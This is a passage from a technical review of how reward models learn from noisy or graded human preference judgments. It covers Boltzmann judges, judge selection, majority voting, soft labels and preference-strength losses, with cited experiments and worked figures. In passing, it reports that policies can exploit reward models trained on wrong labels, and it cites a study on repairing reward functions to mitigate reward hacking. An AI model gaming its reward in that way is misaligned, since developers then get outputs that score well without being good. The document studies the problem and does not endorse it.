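Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting at which the learner, given enough data, did better than with the rational agent. The exception was a bias modeled on prospect theory, which makes the agent weigh losses and gains differently. With 30 steps of behavior, moderately strong optimism worked best, followed by the illusion of control and then Boltzmann noise at β = 10. Many other settings, especially the extreme ones, were worse than rationality, so the result doesn't show that irrationality helps in general.

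Most of these agents are biased rather than noisy. In the earlier example of padded answers, bias misled the learner, which didn't know about it. In these simulations the learner knows the bias exactly, and a known bias helps if it makes behavior depend more on the reward. In one simulation, an agent crosses a small grid containing a hole, a large reward and a smaller one. The rational agent always takes the detour to the large reward. A short-sighted agent, which plans only five steps ahead, goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything. The learner can therefore tell whether the smaller reward is zero by watching the short-sighted agent, but not by watching the rational one.

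The same thing happened in a simulation of a car merging into another lane. The learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping to a target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four weights. The learner's log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer) was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 it would get by giving all four weights equal probability. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough. This lowered the loss to 0.690, about what the learner would get if it had narrowed the four weights down to two equally likely ones.

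Chan and colleagues prove that graded noise can make the difference between learning nothing about a reward and identifying it exactly. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between an action worth θ, a whole number from 1 to some maximum, and an action worth nothing. A rational agent always takes the first action, so an observer learns nothing about θ from its behavior. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability σ(βθ), which differs for every θ, so an observer can identify θ exactly from its choice probabilities.

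This generalizes the example of the 100–0 and 73–27 records and has the same limitation. The proof assumes the learner sees the agent's exact choice probabilities, which would take unlimited data. At β = 1, the agent picks the worthless action about once in 8,100 choices when θ is 9 and about once in 22,000 when θ is 10. A learner would need tens of thousands of choices to tell these two values of θ apart.

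Chan and colleagues argue that even when a rational agent is available, copying its behavior is no substitute for learning its rewards, because copying fails when circumstances change. Suppose the agent's best action is the same whether some outcome is worth 2 or 3. Later, the agent must decide whether to take a gamble with a 2/7 chance of that outcome and a 5/7 chance of losing 1. The gamble is worth taking if the outcome is worth 3 but not if it is worth 2, and the learner can't tell which from the agent's earlier behavior.

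*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that are still learning to act well. An observer who knows only that an agent's average performance approaches the best available can in general infer only the agent's preferred action in each state. If the agent follows the Boltzmann formula, the observer can bound the error in the inferred rewards, and the bound depends on how often the agent visits each state.

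### Choosing among 21 judges

Barnett and colleagues applied the idea to comparisons. Their learner recommends restaurants, each described by its cleanliness and spiciness, both rated from 1 to 10, and by whether it suits vegans. The reward is a weighted sum of these three features, with weights from −10 to 10. The learner can ask any of 21 judges and is given their β values, which are evenly spaced from 0 to 4.

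In each round, the program draws two random restaurants. For every judge, the learner calculates the expected error of its belief about the weights after that judge answers. It then queries the judge whose answer would leave the lowest expected error. Barnett and colleagues ran 100 rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times with new true weights. On both squared distance from the true weights and log loss, this method had lower error than always querying the β = 4 judge, always querying the β = 1 judge, or querying a random judge.

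The chosen judge's β started high, while the learner was still finding out which restaurant in a pair was better, and fell once the learner mainly needed to find out how much better it was.

A smaller example shows how the switch happens. Suppose the learner thinks a gap is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3. Its uncertainty, measured as variance, is 5. An answer then reduces it as follows:

| What the learner believes | Variance now | Expected after one answer at β = 1 | Expected after one answer at β = 5 |
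|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is −3, −1, 1 or 3 | 5 | 2.48 | 1.03 |
| The gap is 1 or 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.997 |

In the first row, the sharper judge removes far more uncertainty than the noisier one. In the second row, the learner already knows which option is better. The sharper judge would pick that option almost every time at either gap, so its choice removes 0.3% of the remaining uncertainty, while the noisier judge's choice removes 9%.

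Barnett and colleagues also warn against the common rule of choosing questions to eliminate as much of the learner's current belief as possible. That rule favors judges with a high β, because their answers lead the learner to discard more possibilities, but the remaining belief isn't necessarily more accurate.

With the weights and features in this experiment, the gap in reward between two random restaurants has a standard deviation of about 30. At a gap of 30, even a judge with β = 0.2, the noisiest apart from the one who flips coins, makes a mistake only about once in 400 comparisons. A judge with β = 4 makes mistakes only on pairs that are almost tied. Barnett and colleagues were therefore comparing judges who were nearly all close to perfect on a typical pair, and the theory predicts that more noise should help such judges teach the reward model.

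Part of the benefit probably comes from estimating the overall scale of the weights more accurately. If the gaps are treated as normally distributed, the earlier formula for scale implies that 100 answers leave a standard error of about 96% of the scale at β = 4, compared with about 23% at β = 0.2. (The known limits on the weights reduce both.) Both error measures count a wrong scale as error, but a developer who trains a policy can correct for it by adjusting the penalty τ. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of better estimates of the weights' relative sizes, where errors are harder to correct.

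Later methods choose the question and the judge together. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects the combinations of question and judge that most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine all the weights together. It gives each judge a separate β for each type of question, whereas Liu and colleagues note that many other methods treat a judge's expertise as constant across contexts. *Dual Active Learning* also criticizes earlier designs for approximating human choices with a linear model. That approximation omits the factor p(1 − p), so it doesn't capture why a near-perfect judge is uninformative on easy pairs.

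### Three professors and the price of a question

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study a learner that, unlike Barnett and colleagues' learner, must act as well as learn, when every question takes time or money. They call this problem a hidden utility bandit. At each step, the learner either takes an action, which earns a reward it can't see, or asks a judge to compare two outcomes.

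In the main example, a system recommends AI conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1. At one conference, 80% of the papers are about applications and 20% are about theory, so the average value is 6.6. At another, 20% are about applications and 80% are about benchmarks, so the average is 5.6 and the first conference is the better recommendation. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The order of the three types is the same in both cases, so the system needs information about how much each type is worth.

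The learner can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues write that the second professor will sometimes be more informative than the third. This is correct in principle but hardly matters with these β values. The professor with β = 0.01 picks the better type 50.75% of the time at a gap of 3 and 50.25% at a gap of 1. Telling those rates apart takes about 40,000 answers, but the simulations lasted only 1,000 steps. The professor with β = 50 in practice never errs at either gap. The most informative judge for a gap of 3 would have a β of 0.8, and none of the three professors is close to that.

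Freedman and colleagues' algorithm plans several steps ahead and decides both when to ask a question and whom to ask. They ran it 25 times on each of 20 versions of this task. It earned more reward than methods that ask questions for a fixed period and then stop, and it estimated the papers' values more accurately. It also did much better than a version that could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time. That version typically failed to identify the best conference.

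These results are good evidence for choosing judges individually but weak evidence for choosing noisy ones. A learner that picks professors at random wastes two-thirds of its questions on people whose answers are random or nearly random, so it would gain a lot just by avoiding them. The fixed-period methods were also at a disadvantage because they estimated the papers' values from the answers of the professor with β = 0.01.

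As the professors charged more for answers, the algorithm asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference, and earned slightly less reward overall.

Prices matter more in the second example, a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines in which medical tests act as the judges. A symptom survey has a β of 0.36 and costs $1.20, an antigen test has a β of 1.32 and costs $42, and a laboratory PCR test has a β of 2.54 and costs $62. The algorithm found the best vaccine with few tests. The fixed-period methods also found it but paid for many more tests. A method that vaccinated people at random earned slightly more reward during the trial because it paid for no tests, but it never learned which vaccine was best.

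These prices give the noisiest test an advantage unrelated to saturation. At a gap of 1, a PCR test carries about 14 times as much Fisher information as a survey but costs about 52 times as much, so a learner with a fixed budget would measure the gap more precisely with surveys.

### When the learner is wrong about the judge

Chan and colleagues also tested a learner with the wrong model of the judge, which assumed Boltzmann noise at β = 10 while watching agents with other kinds of irrationality. The resulting losses were much larger than any difference between kinds of irrationality when the learner modeled each one correctly. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial belief.

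In the grid, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. More observations of the same agent make the learner more certain of this wrong conclusion.

A learner with only an approximate model of the agent's irrationality often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This was true of a learner that knew the type of irrationality but not its strength, and of one that knew the agent was short-sighted but had the wrong formula for short-sightedness. Later, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derived exact conditions for how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the learner draws faulty conclusions about the reward.

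A learner can also use the right formula with the wrong β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this on a grid with 1,000 candidate reward functions. The learner received five pieces of feedback, either demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot. They compared a learner that assumed β = 1, one that knew the true β, and one that estimated β from 20 earlier answers about known rewards. The learner that estimated β did nearly as well as the one that knew it. Assuming β = 1 made learning much worse when the simulated person was noisier than that, but only slightly worse when the person was more reliable.

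They explain the asymmetry with three short proofs:

1. If the person never errs, the true reward fits the answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes.
2. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the learner becomes after each answer.
3. If the person does make a mistake, the probability that the learner gives to that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

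For example, suppose a judge picks the worse answer when the gap is 3. At an assumed β of 1, the chance of this mistake is 5%, so the learner becomes a little less confident in the true reward. At an assumed β of 5, the chance is about 1 in 3 million, so a single mistake practically rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a low β without a good estimate.

That advice suits a learner that must choose from a fixed list of rewards after a few answers. If a model can freely rescale all its rewards, a wrong β changes their overall scale but not their relative sizes. If the goal is to measure gaps on a fixed scale, using half the true β doubles every gap, so underestimating β is harmful too.

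Ghosal and colleagues also tried treating biased people as merely noisy. Estimating β improved the results when the simulated person was short-sighted or cared mainly about extreme events, though the learner still often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. Estimating β didn't help at all with optimism, yet optimism was the most informative irrationality in Chan and colleagues' main experiment. The same bias can be the most useful or among the hardest to handle, depending on whether the learner models it correctly.

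Their experiment with seven people, each pursuing rewards the researchers had specified, gives some idea of where human judges fall. Estimating β improved the results for demonstrations, which were difficult because the controls were slippery. Adjusting β made little difference for comparisons because they were easy and the participants answered almost perfectly. People comparing clear alternatives can therefore be near the saturated end of the range, though seven people on a toy task is a very small sample.

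An alternative is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which uses no noise formula and assumes only a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behavior. The learner can then discard any reward function that would put a demonstrator beyond that limit. The paper proves that imperfect demonstrators can be enough to recover the rewards that would make an ideal demonstrator's behavior optimal, provided the behavior is varied enough. The learner gives up the information in error rates but no longer depends on the errors following a particular formula.

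### Noisy labels for language models

The simulations above use very simple reward functions, such as a weighted sum of three features. Two recent studies varied graded noise in other settings, and neither found a benefit from it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons to correct a faulty reward function in a small grid world. Raising the simulated judge's temperature from 1 to 1.1 made no difference, and doubling it made the results worse. Doubling the temperature halves β, which lowers the judge's accuracy from 90% to 75% on pairs it had labeled correctly 90% of the time. The study didn't test temperatures below 1, so it doesn't show whether a less noisy judge would have given better or worse results.

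The largest test is in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which examines how much a language model's answers improve as developers collect more comparisons. The paper's theory predicts that the gain grows like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as long as the policy is allowed to move far enough from its starting point. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 therefore multiplies the predicted gain by only about 1.4.

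Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the true rewards. A smaller language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the judge compared them in 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. They tested each trained model by best-of-N selection, with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any N.

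For the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always choosing the answer with the higher score. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The predicted trend persisted but fitted less closely. R², the share of the variation that the trend explains, moved as follows:

| Reward model | Way of using its scores | R² without noise | R² with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
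| 0.6 billion | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6 billion | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Best-of-N | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7 billion | Reweighting | 0.989 | 0.953 |

"Reweighting" multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its score, as in the formula for the best policy. With the noisy labels and the smallest model, a trend in plain log M fit slightly better than the predicted one, but chance could easily explain the difference.

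R² measures how regularly the reward rises with more data, not how high it gets, so these figures don't show whether the noisy labels trained better or worse reward models. But the relationship between data and performance held, although a third of the pairs had wrong labels and each answer appeared in only one comparison. The reward models must have averaged out many of the errors by pooling similar pairs.

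To prove that a given gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues imagine comparing every pair within a set of answers once. A perfect judge's labels then give the exact ranking. With a noisy judge, the learner averages out the errors by ranking answers on their share of wins, which approaches the true ranking only as the set grows. The same square-root trend therefore holds under noise, but only with more comparisons, which they suggest is why the fit is looser.

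Their proof doesn't establish how many more comparisons are needed. When the scale of the noise equals the standard deviation of the rewards, the bound on the reward lost to ranking errors falls below one standard deviation only after about 10^70 comparisons. The real loss is surely far smaller, since the trend was already visible with at most 300,000 comparisons, but the bound is too loose to estimate it.

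This experiment also wasn't designed to find a benefit from noise. Its error rate of 33.6% is about what a judge with β = 1 would produce in the earlier dataset with normally distributed gaps. That judge was already too noisy, since a judge with β = 5 was more informative about both direction and scale. Best-of-N selection also depends only on order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* similarly argues that a reward model for choosing outputs needs to rank them correctly but not to predict how often people would prefer each one. A direct test would train reward models at several β values on the same pairs, with some wide gaps and few near-ties, and compare the sizes of the learned and true gaps.

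### Where the simulated errors get their information

In every experiment here that favors graded noise, the researchers programmed the judge's errors to reveal the size of the gap between the true rewards. The program subtracts one true reward from the other and uses the result to set the chance of a mistake. The learner then applies the same formula in reverse. The simulation can show how efficiently a learner extracts the information that the researchers built into the errors.

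A human judge has no such formula to follow. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that an agent would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly to make mistakes at exactly the Boltzmann rate. This makes the formula an odd description of someone who errs because judging is hard. People might still approximate it, as the drift-diffusion model suggests, but a simulated judge can't show whether they do.

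The assumption that β is known is easier to drop. *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, for example, estimates the rewards and each worker's β together, and Freedman and colleagues estimate β from repeated answers about the same pair. Both methods still rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, so they can correct a wrong value of β but can't correct for judge errors that don't follow the formula.

The small reward functions are a harder limitation to get around. A learner with 64 candidates can calculate its exact belief after every answer and find the most informative judge by trying them all. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that a neural reward model would need approximations instead. It would also have to distinguish a judge's graded errors from differences between answers that it hasn't yet learned to recognize. If a judge prefers an answer that the model scores lower, the judge may have made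 a mistake on a close call, or the model may not yet account for something the judge saw. Barnett and colleagues' learner works with three known features and a known formula, so the second possibility never arises.

Based on their results, Chan and colleagues go further and suggest training people to behave irrationally in a known way when they demonstrate a task to a robot, for instance by planning only a few steps ahead, so that the learner could model their bias. The researchers did not test whether people can do this consistently.

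## Training experiments that keep or discard disagreement and strength of preference

A search found no direct test of the case for noisy judges. Such a test would train full-size reward models on labels from either precise or error-prone people, then compare how well the models recover the sizes of reward gaps. The closest evidence comes from experiments on keeping or discarding disagreement in the labels, and on recording how strongly each judge prefers the winner.

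Researchers often treat disagreement as a defect. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), which trains reward models for generated video, considers examples with widely varying human scores unsuitable for training until they are calibrated. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models memorize wrong labels, which a policy can then exploit, but also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A similar pattern would appear if judges disagreed more when two responses were closer in quality, so a developer who removes disagreement may also remove information about strength of preference.

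### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote is a simple way to remove disagreement. Suppose 11 judges with β = 1 compare two answers with a reward gap of 1, and 8 of them prefer A. A learner that keeps every vote estimates the gap as log(8/3), or 0.98. If it keeps only "A wins", it has the same record a perfect judge would have given it.

The majority vote of several noisy judges acts like a single, more consistent judge. On close pairs, the majority of 11 judges with β = 1 behaves like one judge with β of about 2.7, and the majority of 25 like one with β of about 4. The effective β grows with the square root of the number of votes.

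The majority label is computed from the votes alone, so it can't contain more information about the gap than the votes do. With 11 judges at β = 1, it keeps 67% of the votes' Fisher information at a tie, 26% at a gap of 1, and 0.03% at a gap of 3.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out the cost for a whole dataset. In their model, m people each give a yes-or-no label to every example, and the chance of "yes" depends on a weighted sum of the example's features. Comparisons fit this model if the features are the differences between two answers. One learner fits a logistic regression to every vote, and another fits one to the majority labels. With normally distributed features, the variance of the estimated direction depends on m as follows:

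| | Keeps every vote | Keeps only the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Learner assumes the right error formula | Falls as 1/m | Falls as 1/√m |
| Learner assumes the wrong error formula | Levels off | Falls as 1/√m |

If the learner uses the right formula, quadrupling the votes per example cuts the variance to a quarter when it keeps every vote, but only to a half when it keeps just the majority verdict. With m votes per example, the majority verdict is uncertain only for examples within about 1/√m of a tie, so only about that share of the examples is informative.

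Majority labels also distort the scale. If a learner treats them as ordinary votes, its weights come out too large by a factor that grows as √m for m votes per pair. With 25 votes per pair from judges at β = 1, the estimated gaps are about 4.5 times too wide. A developer can correct a uniform error like this by adjusting the penalty τ. But even if the learner accounts for the voting, the variance of its scale estimate grows as √m. This matches the earlier formula, in which information about scale falls as 1/β.

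The effect of extra votes per pair also depends on how common near-ties are. Suppose the share of pairs with a gap below some small ε shrinks as ε^k, so a larger k means fewer near-ties. Normally distributed gaps have k = 1. Cheng and colleagues prove that the variance of the direction learned from majority labels scales as m^((k−2)/2), where m is the number of votes per pair. Extra votes stop helping at k = 2, and above 2 they make the estimate worse, because the majority labels become nearly perfect and many different directions fit them.

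If the learner has the wrong formula for the judges' errors, collecting more votes on the same examples doesn't remove the resulting error in the direction (second row of the table). Majority voting helps here because the majority label depends mainly on whether the choice probability is above or below one half, which makes it less sensitive to the formula. Cheng and colleagues show that a learner can regain the faster 1/m rate by first estimating each judge's reliability accurately and then fitting the model to all the votes.

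These results assume that all judges apply the same weights and differ only in how often they err. They also compare m votes with one label made from those same m votes, so they show the value of keeping votes that a developer has already paid for. A naturally sharp judge supplies a similar label for the price of one vote. As calculated earlier, when the data contain near-ties, one label from a judge at β = 5 gives more information about direction than one from a judge at β = 1.

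Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of two similar bird species, each labeled by 39 online workers. They trained classifiers on the labels of up to 35 workers and repeated the experiment 100 times. Classifiers trained on every vote predicted held-out labels better than those trained on majority votes, and they gave better estimates of the share of workers who chose each species.

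Another experiment used simulated labelers, and the learner was given the formula for their errors. Training on every vote worked better than majority voting and better than two methods that estimate labelers' reliability before combining their votes. Those two methods produced better classifiers when they output probabilities instead of a single winning label.

### Image classifiers trained on human errors

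For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people to sort 10,000 tiny images into ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck, and collected about 51 judgments per image. They trained eight kinds of neural network on the share of people who chose each category, a form of soft label that preserves disagreement. As a control, they trained the same networks on the one correct category.

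| Test images | Measure | Correct category only | Human soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images | Accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Same source as the training images | Cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Least similar to the training images | Accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Least similar to the training images | Cross-entropy | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Cross-entropy penalizes a network for giving a low probability to the correct category, so lower is better. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Peterson and colleagues also tried other ways of softening the labels, but these matched human uncertainty less closely.

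This is the clearest experimental evidence that a model can learn something from people's errors that it doesn't learn from correct answers. If some people mistake a particular cat for a dog, a network can learn that the image looks more like a dog than a truck. But these errors show which categories look alike, whereas a reward model has to learn how much better one answer is than another. The soft labels also took 51 judgments per image, which cost about 38 cents, while the control needed one label. The experiment doesn't show whether spending the same money on correct labels for more images would have worked better.

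The benefit may also depend on how hard the images are. Cheng and colleagues reused these judgments, turning the task into ten yes-or-no problems and fitting simple linear classifiers. Keeping every vote made little difference on the full dataset, because more than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and on those the crowd's votes matched a perfect judge's. Keeping every vote helped when they restricted the data to 441 images on which at most 90% of people agreed.

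### Asking judges how much better an answer is

A developer can ask judges how strongly they prefer an answer instead of inferring it from their errors. Offering the options "slightly better" and "much better" adds thresholds away from zero, like the moving threshold described earlier. Suppose a judge with β = 5 switches from "slightly" to "much" at a gap of exactly 1, and the learner is given this threshold. On a pair with that gap, the judge chooses each of these two options about half the time. Measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.1 then takes at most 16 labels, instead of the 602 needed when the judge only names the winner.

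The sharp judge is so informative here because the gap is at a threshold. When the gap is far from any threshold, the graded answers become predictable too. The highest category also has no upper limit, so a judge might say "much better" about both a clearer explanation and the removal of lethal advice.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected graded comparisons for reward models at NVIDIA. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings of each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

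This filtering raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878. Some increase was inevitable because the procedure selected similar ratings. The filtering also removed the close pairs, which carry most of the information a sharp judge can give. The dataset therefore records strength of preference but lacks much of the disagreement that could have been a second measure of it.

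Wang and colleagues compared three losses, with m set to 1, 2 or 3 for increasingly strong preferences and d for the winner's score minus the loser's:

| Loss | Formula | RewardBench score | Score when starting from a model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(d) | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | −m × log σ(d) | 92.7 | 93.7 |

RewardBench checks whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score, so these results measure how well the model ranks answers. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating strong preferences in the dataset. It may do better because it gives more weight to the pairs with the most reliable labels, even if the model doesn't learn correctly how much better one answer is than the other.

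Neither modified loss determines those sizes by itself. If a model can adjust each pair independently, d keeps growing during training under all three losses. After the 1,000 units of training used in the earlier example, d is about 6.9 for a slight preference and 8.0 for a strong one under the scaled loss, and 7.9 and 9.9 under the margin loss. The judges rated the strong preference 3 and the slight one 1, but the learned gaps differ by at most a quarter.

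The ratings seem to measure something consistent. The strength of preference between two answers correlated at 0.90 with the difference between their separate helpfulness ratings. However, the annotators rated the individual answers just before comparing them, so the two measures weren't independent.

### Treating a graded answer as a probability

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give each graded label a numerical meaning. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. A learner using the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 can then aim for a gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, between the two answers' rewards after a single label. The method requires the mean label for any pair to equal the share of people who prefer the first answer.

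Finer labels help because they vary less. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. A yes-or-no label is 1 or 0, with an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24. A five-level label with the values 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 can have the same average if it is 0.5 two-thirds of the time and 0.8 the rest. Its variance is then 0.02, so one such label measures the share of people who prefer A about as well as 12 yes-or-no labels.

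Liu, Pan and colleagues tested this with a reward model of 27 billion parameters as the judge. They converted the differences between its scores into probabilities and generated labels with different numbers of levels. They then trained two small language models as reward models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels used in training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
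|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The two-level labels are the ones an ordinary Bradley–Terry judge would give. The experiment shows that knowing a judge's choice probability is better than seeing one choice drawn from it. It included no judge who always picked the higher-scoring answer, so it doesn't show whether a noisy or a perfect judge would have trained the better model.

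The method also depends on noise, because it defines strength of preference by how much people disagree. A unanimous preference gets a label of 1 however much better the preferred response is.

A second experiment varied the share of ties in the training data. When Liu, Pan and colleagues trained Gemma on 32,768 pairs with no ties, its cross-entropy against the judge's probabilities was 6.48, much worse than the 0.69 a model would score by giving every answer a 50% chance. Making a quarter of the pairs ties reduced Gemma's cross-entropy to 0.60, while accuracy rose only from 83.2% to 84.9%. A reward model can therefore rank most pairs correctly while being far too confident about them, and including ties can largely prevent this.

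### Learning the thresholds from the data

A developer who assigns a number to "slightly better" in advance has to guess how annotators use the words. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the thresholds between categories along with the rewards. In their main model, the chance that a judge's rating falls in category k or lower is σ(ζ_k − d), where ζ_k is the category's upper threshold and d is now the first answer's score minus the second's.

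The paper also proves a limit on what can be learned from graded answers. If the model puts every training pair in its correct category, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so no finite solution is best. Error-free graded answers therefore leave the overall scale unknown, just as error-free choices do. They still show that one gap falls in a higher category than another, which a list of winners does not. The researchers keep the scale finite by adding a penalty on large thresholds.

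Researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with human ratings of preference strength. They compared their methods with the margin and scaled losses and with fixed soft labels, using two benchmarks of ranking accuracy. Their best method had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. With Llama on the HelpSteer2 data, it averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the best of the older methods. With Zephyr on the same data, it averaged 76.8%, against 80.7% for soft labels.

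On 448 held-out pairs, the model trained on strength of preference predicted the exact strength category 29.7% of the time and came within one category 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the scores of models already trained with the older losses. None of these models exceeded 16.1% for the exact category or 48.7% for within one category. Training on strength therefore taught the model something about the size of a preference that the older losses did not.

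Their method also made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley–Terry model. The average score gap on the wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5, which they describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. This reduction is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds may shrink all the scores, including those on correctly ranked pairs. A fair comparison would first put the two models' scores on the same scale.

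Their noise tests show that the method tolerates some misuse of the categories. Moving every label by one category left the RewardBench average between 80.8% and 84.6%, close to the original 84.3%. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random did no harm, but performance declined at higher rates. The tests did not measure the effect of graded noise, because neither made errors more common on close pairs.

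### Inferring strength from agreement and response time

Kaufmann and colleagues estimate strength of preference from data that developers may already have, such as how many annotators agreed or how long each one took. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores for the two responses follow the same order. ResponseRank can sort each annotator's comparisons separately, so a naturally slow person doesn't seem to have weak preferences.

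Under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of the gaps between rewards determines all the rewards except for their zero point and unit. For example, if the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, then B is halfway between the other two. A judge who could rank gaps would therefore reveal relative magnitudes without making any errors.

Response times could in theory reveal even more. In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, evidence drifts at a speed v, equal to the reward gap, until it reaches b or −b. The average position at the end is b × tanh(bv). Since the drift covers a distance of v per unit of time, the average decision time is

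(b/v) × tanh(bv)

A judge with β = 10 (b = 5) almost never errs at a gap of 1 or 3, but takes an average of 5.0 units of time at a gap of 1 and 1.7 at a gap of 3.

In this model, an answer and its response time together provide Fisher information about the gap equal to the average decision time. To estimate a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs 20 timed answers from the β = 10 judge, instead of about 22,000 untimed ones. From a judge with β = 1, it needs 433 timed answers instead of 509 untimed ones. When response times are clean and the threshold is known, the noisier judge's advantage disappears, because a sharper judge spends longer gathering evidence and the time itself reveals the gap.

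Real response times also include reading and typing. Kaufmann and colleagues first simulated response times with noise and differences in speed between annotators. ResponseRank matched the accuracy or gap estimates of ordinary training with 61% to 83% as much data. They then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared language model answers, with four annotations per pair. They trained each version 30 times and tested it on RewardBench 2, a later benchmark:

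| Signal of strength | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, within chance variation |
| Response time | No useful gain |

Response times may have failed because the annotators also had to rate several qualities and explain their choices, which could have hidden the time they spent deciding. The stated strengths had only two levels, and the method could use them only where one annotator's ratings differed.

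ResponseRank worked best when it used agreement, and it then matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Among language model experiments, this result gives the closest support for the idea that disagreement carries information about the size of the gap between two responses. Four judges with β = 1 would be unanimous 29% of the time at a gap of 1 and 82% of the time at a gap of 3. A unanimous vote on one pair is weak evidence of a wide gap, but a reward model can combine such evidence across thousands of pairs.

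RewardBench 2 measures accuracy, so the gain there doesn't show that the model recovered the gaps. Real annotators also disagree because of taste or confusion, which the method can't separate from graded errors. Part of the benefit on MultiPref's test set came from the training method, since even random rankings of strength improved on the main baseline. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, which suggests that the gain from using annotator agreement there depended on real information.

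### Results that favor cleaner labels

The closest experiment to the missing test varied the noise of simulated judges. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the published version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, reports more than 12,000 training experiments with six language models and two datasets. Existing reward models supplied the true rewards. The simulated judges' β values of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 3, 5 and 10 gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. Each reward model learned from 40,000 comparisons and then chose the best of 500 answers.

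Results worsened as the error rate rose. This contradicts a general claim that noisier judges teach a reward model more, but the earlier theory predicts it for best-of-N selection on data with many near-ties. The sharpest judge's 5% error rate suggests that near-ties were common here.

Sun and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier, without the Bradley–Terry formula, to predict whether an answer will win. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased, even though the simulated judges followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Using the right formula for the noise was therefore not enough to make noisy labels preferable.

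The next experiment kept β at 1 and varied which answers the judge compared. For each prompt, the judge compared either the two middle-ranked answers out of ten or the best and the worst. Training on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, while training on the best-worst pairs worked much better. Near-ties are valuable when a sharp judge labels them, but a noisy judge labels them almost at random.

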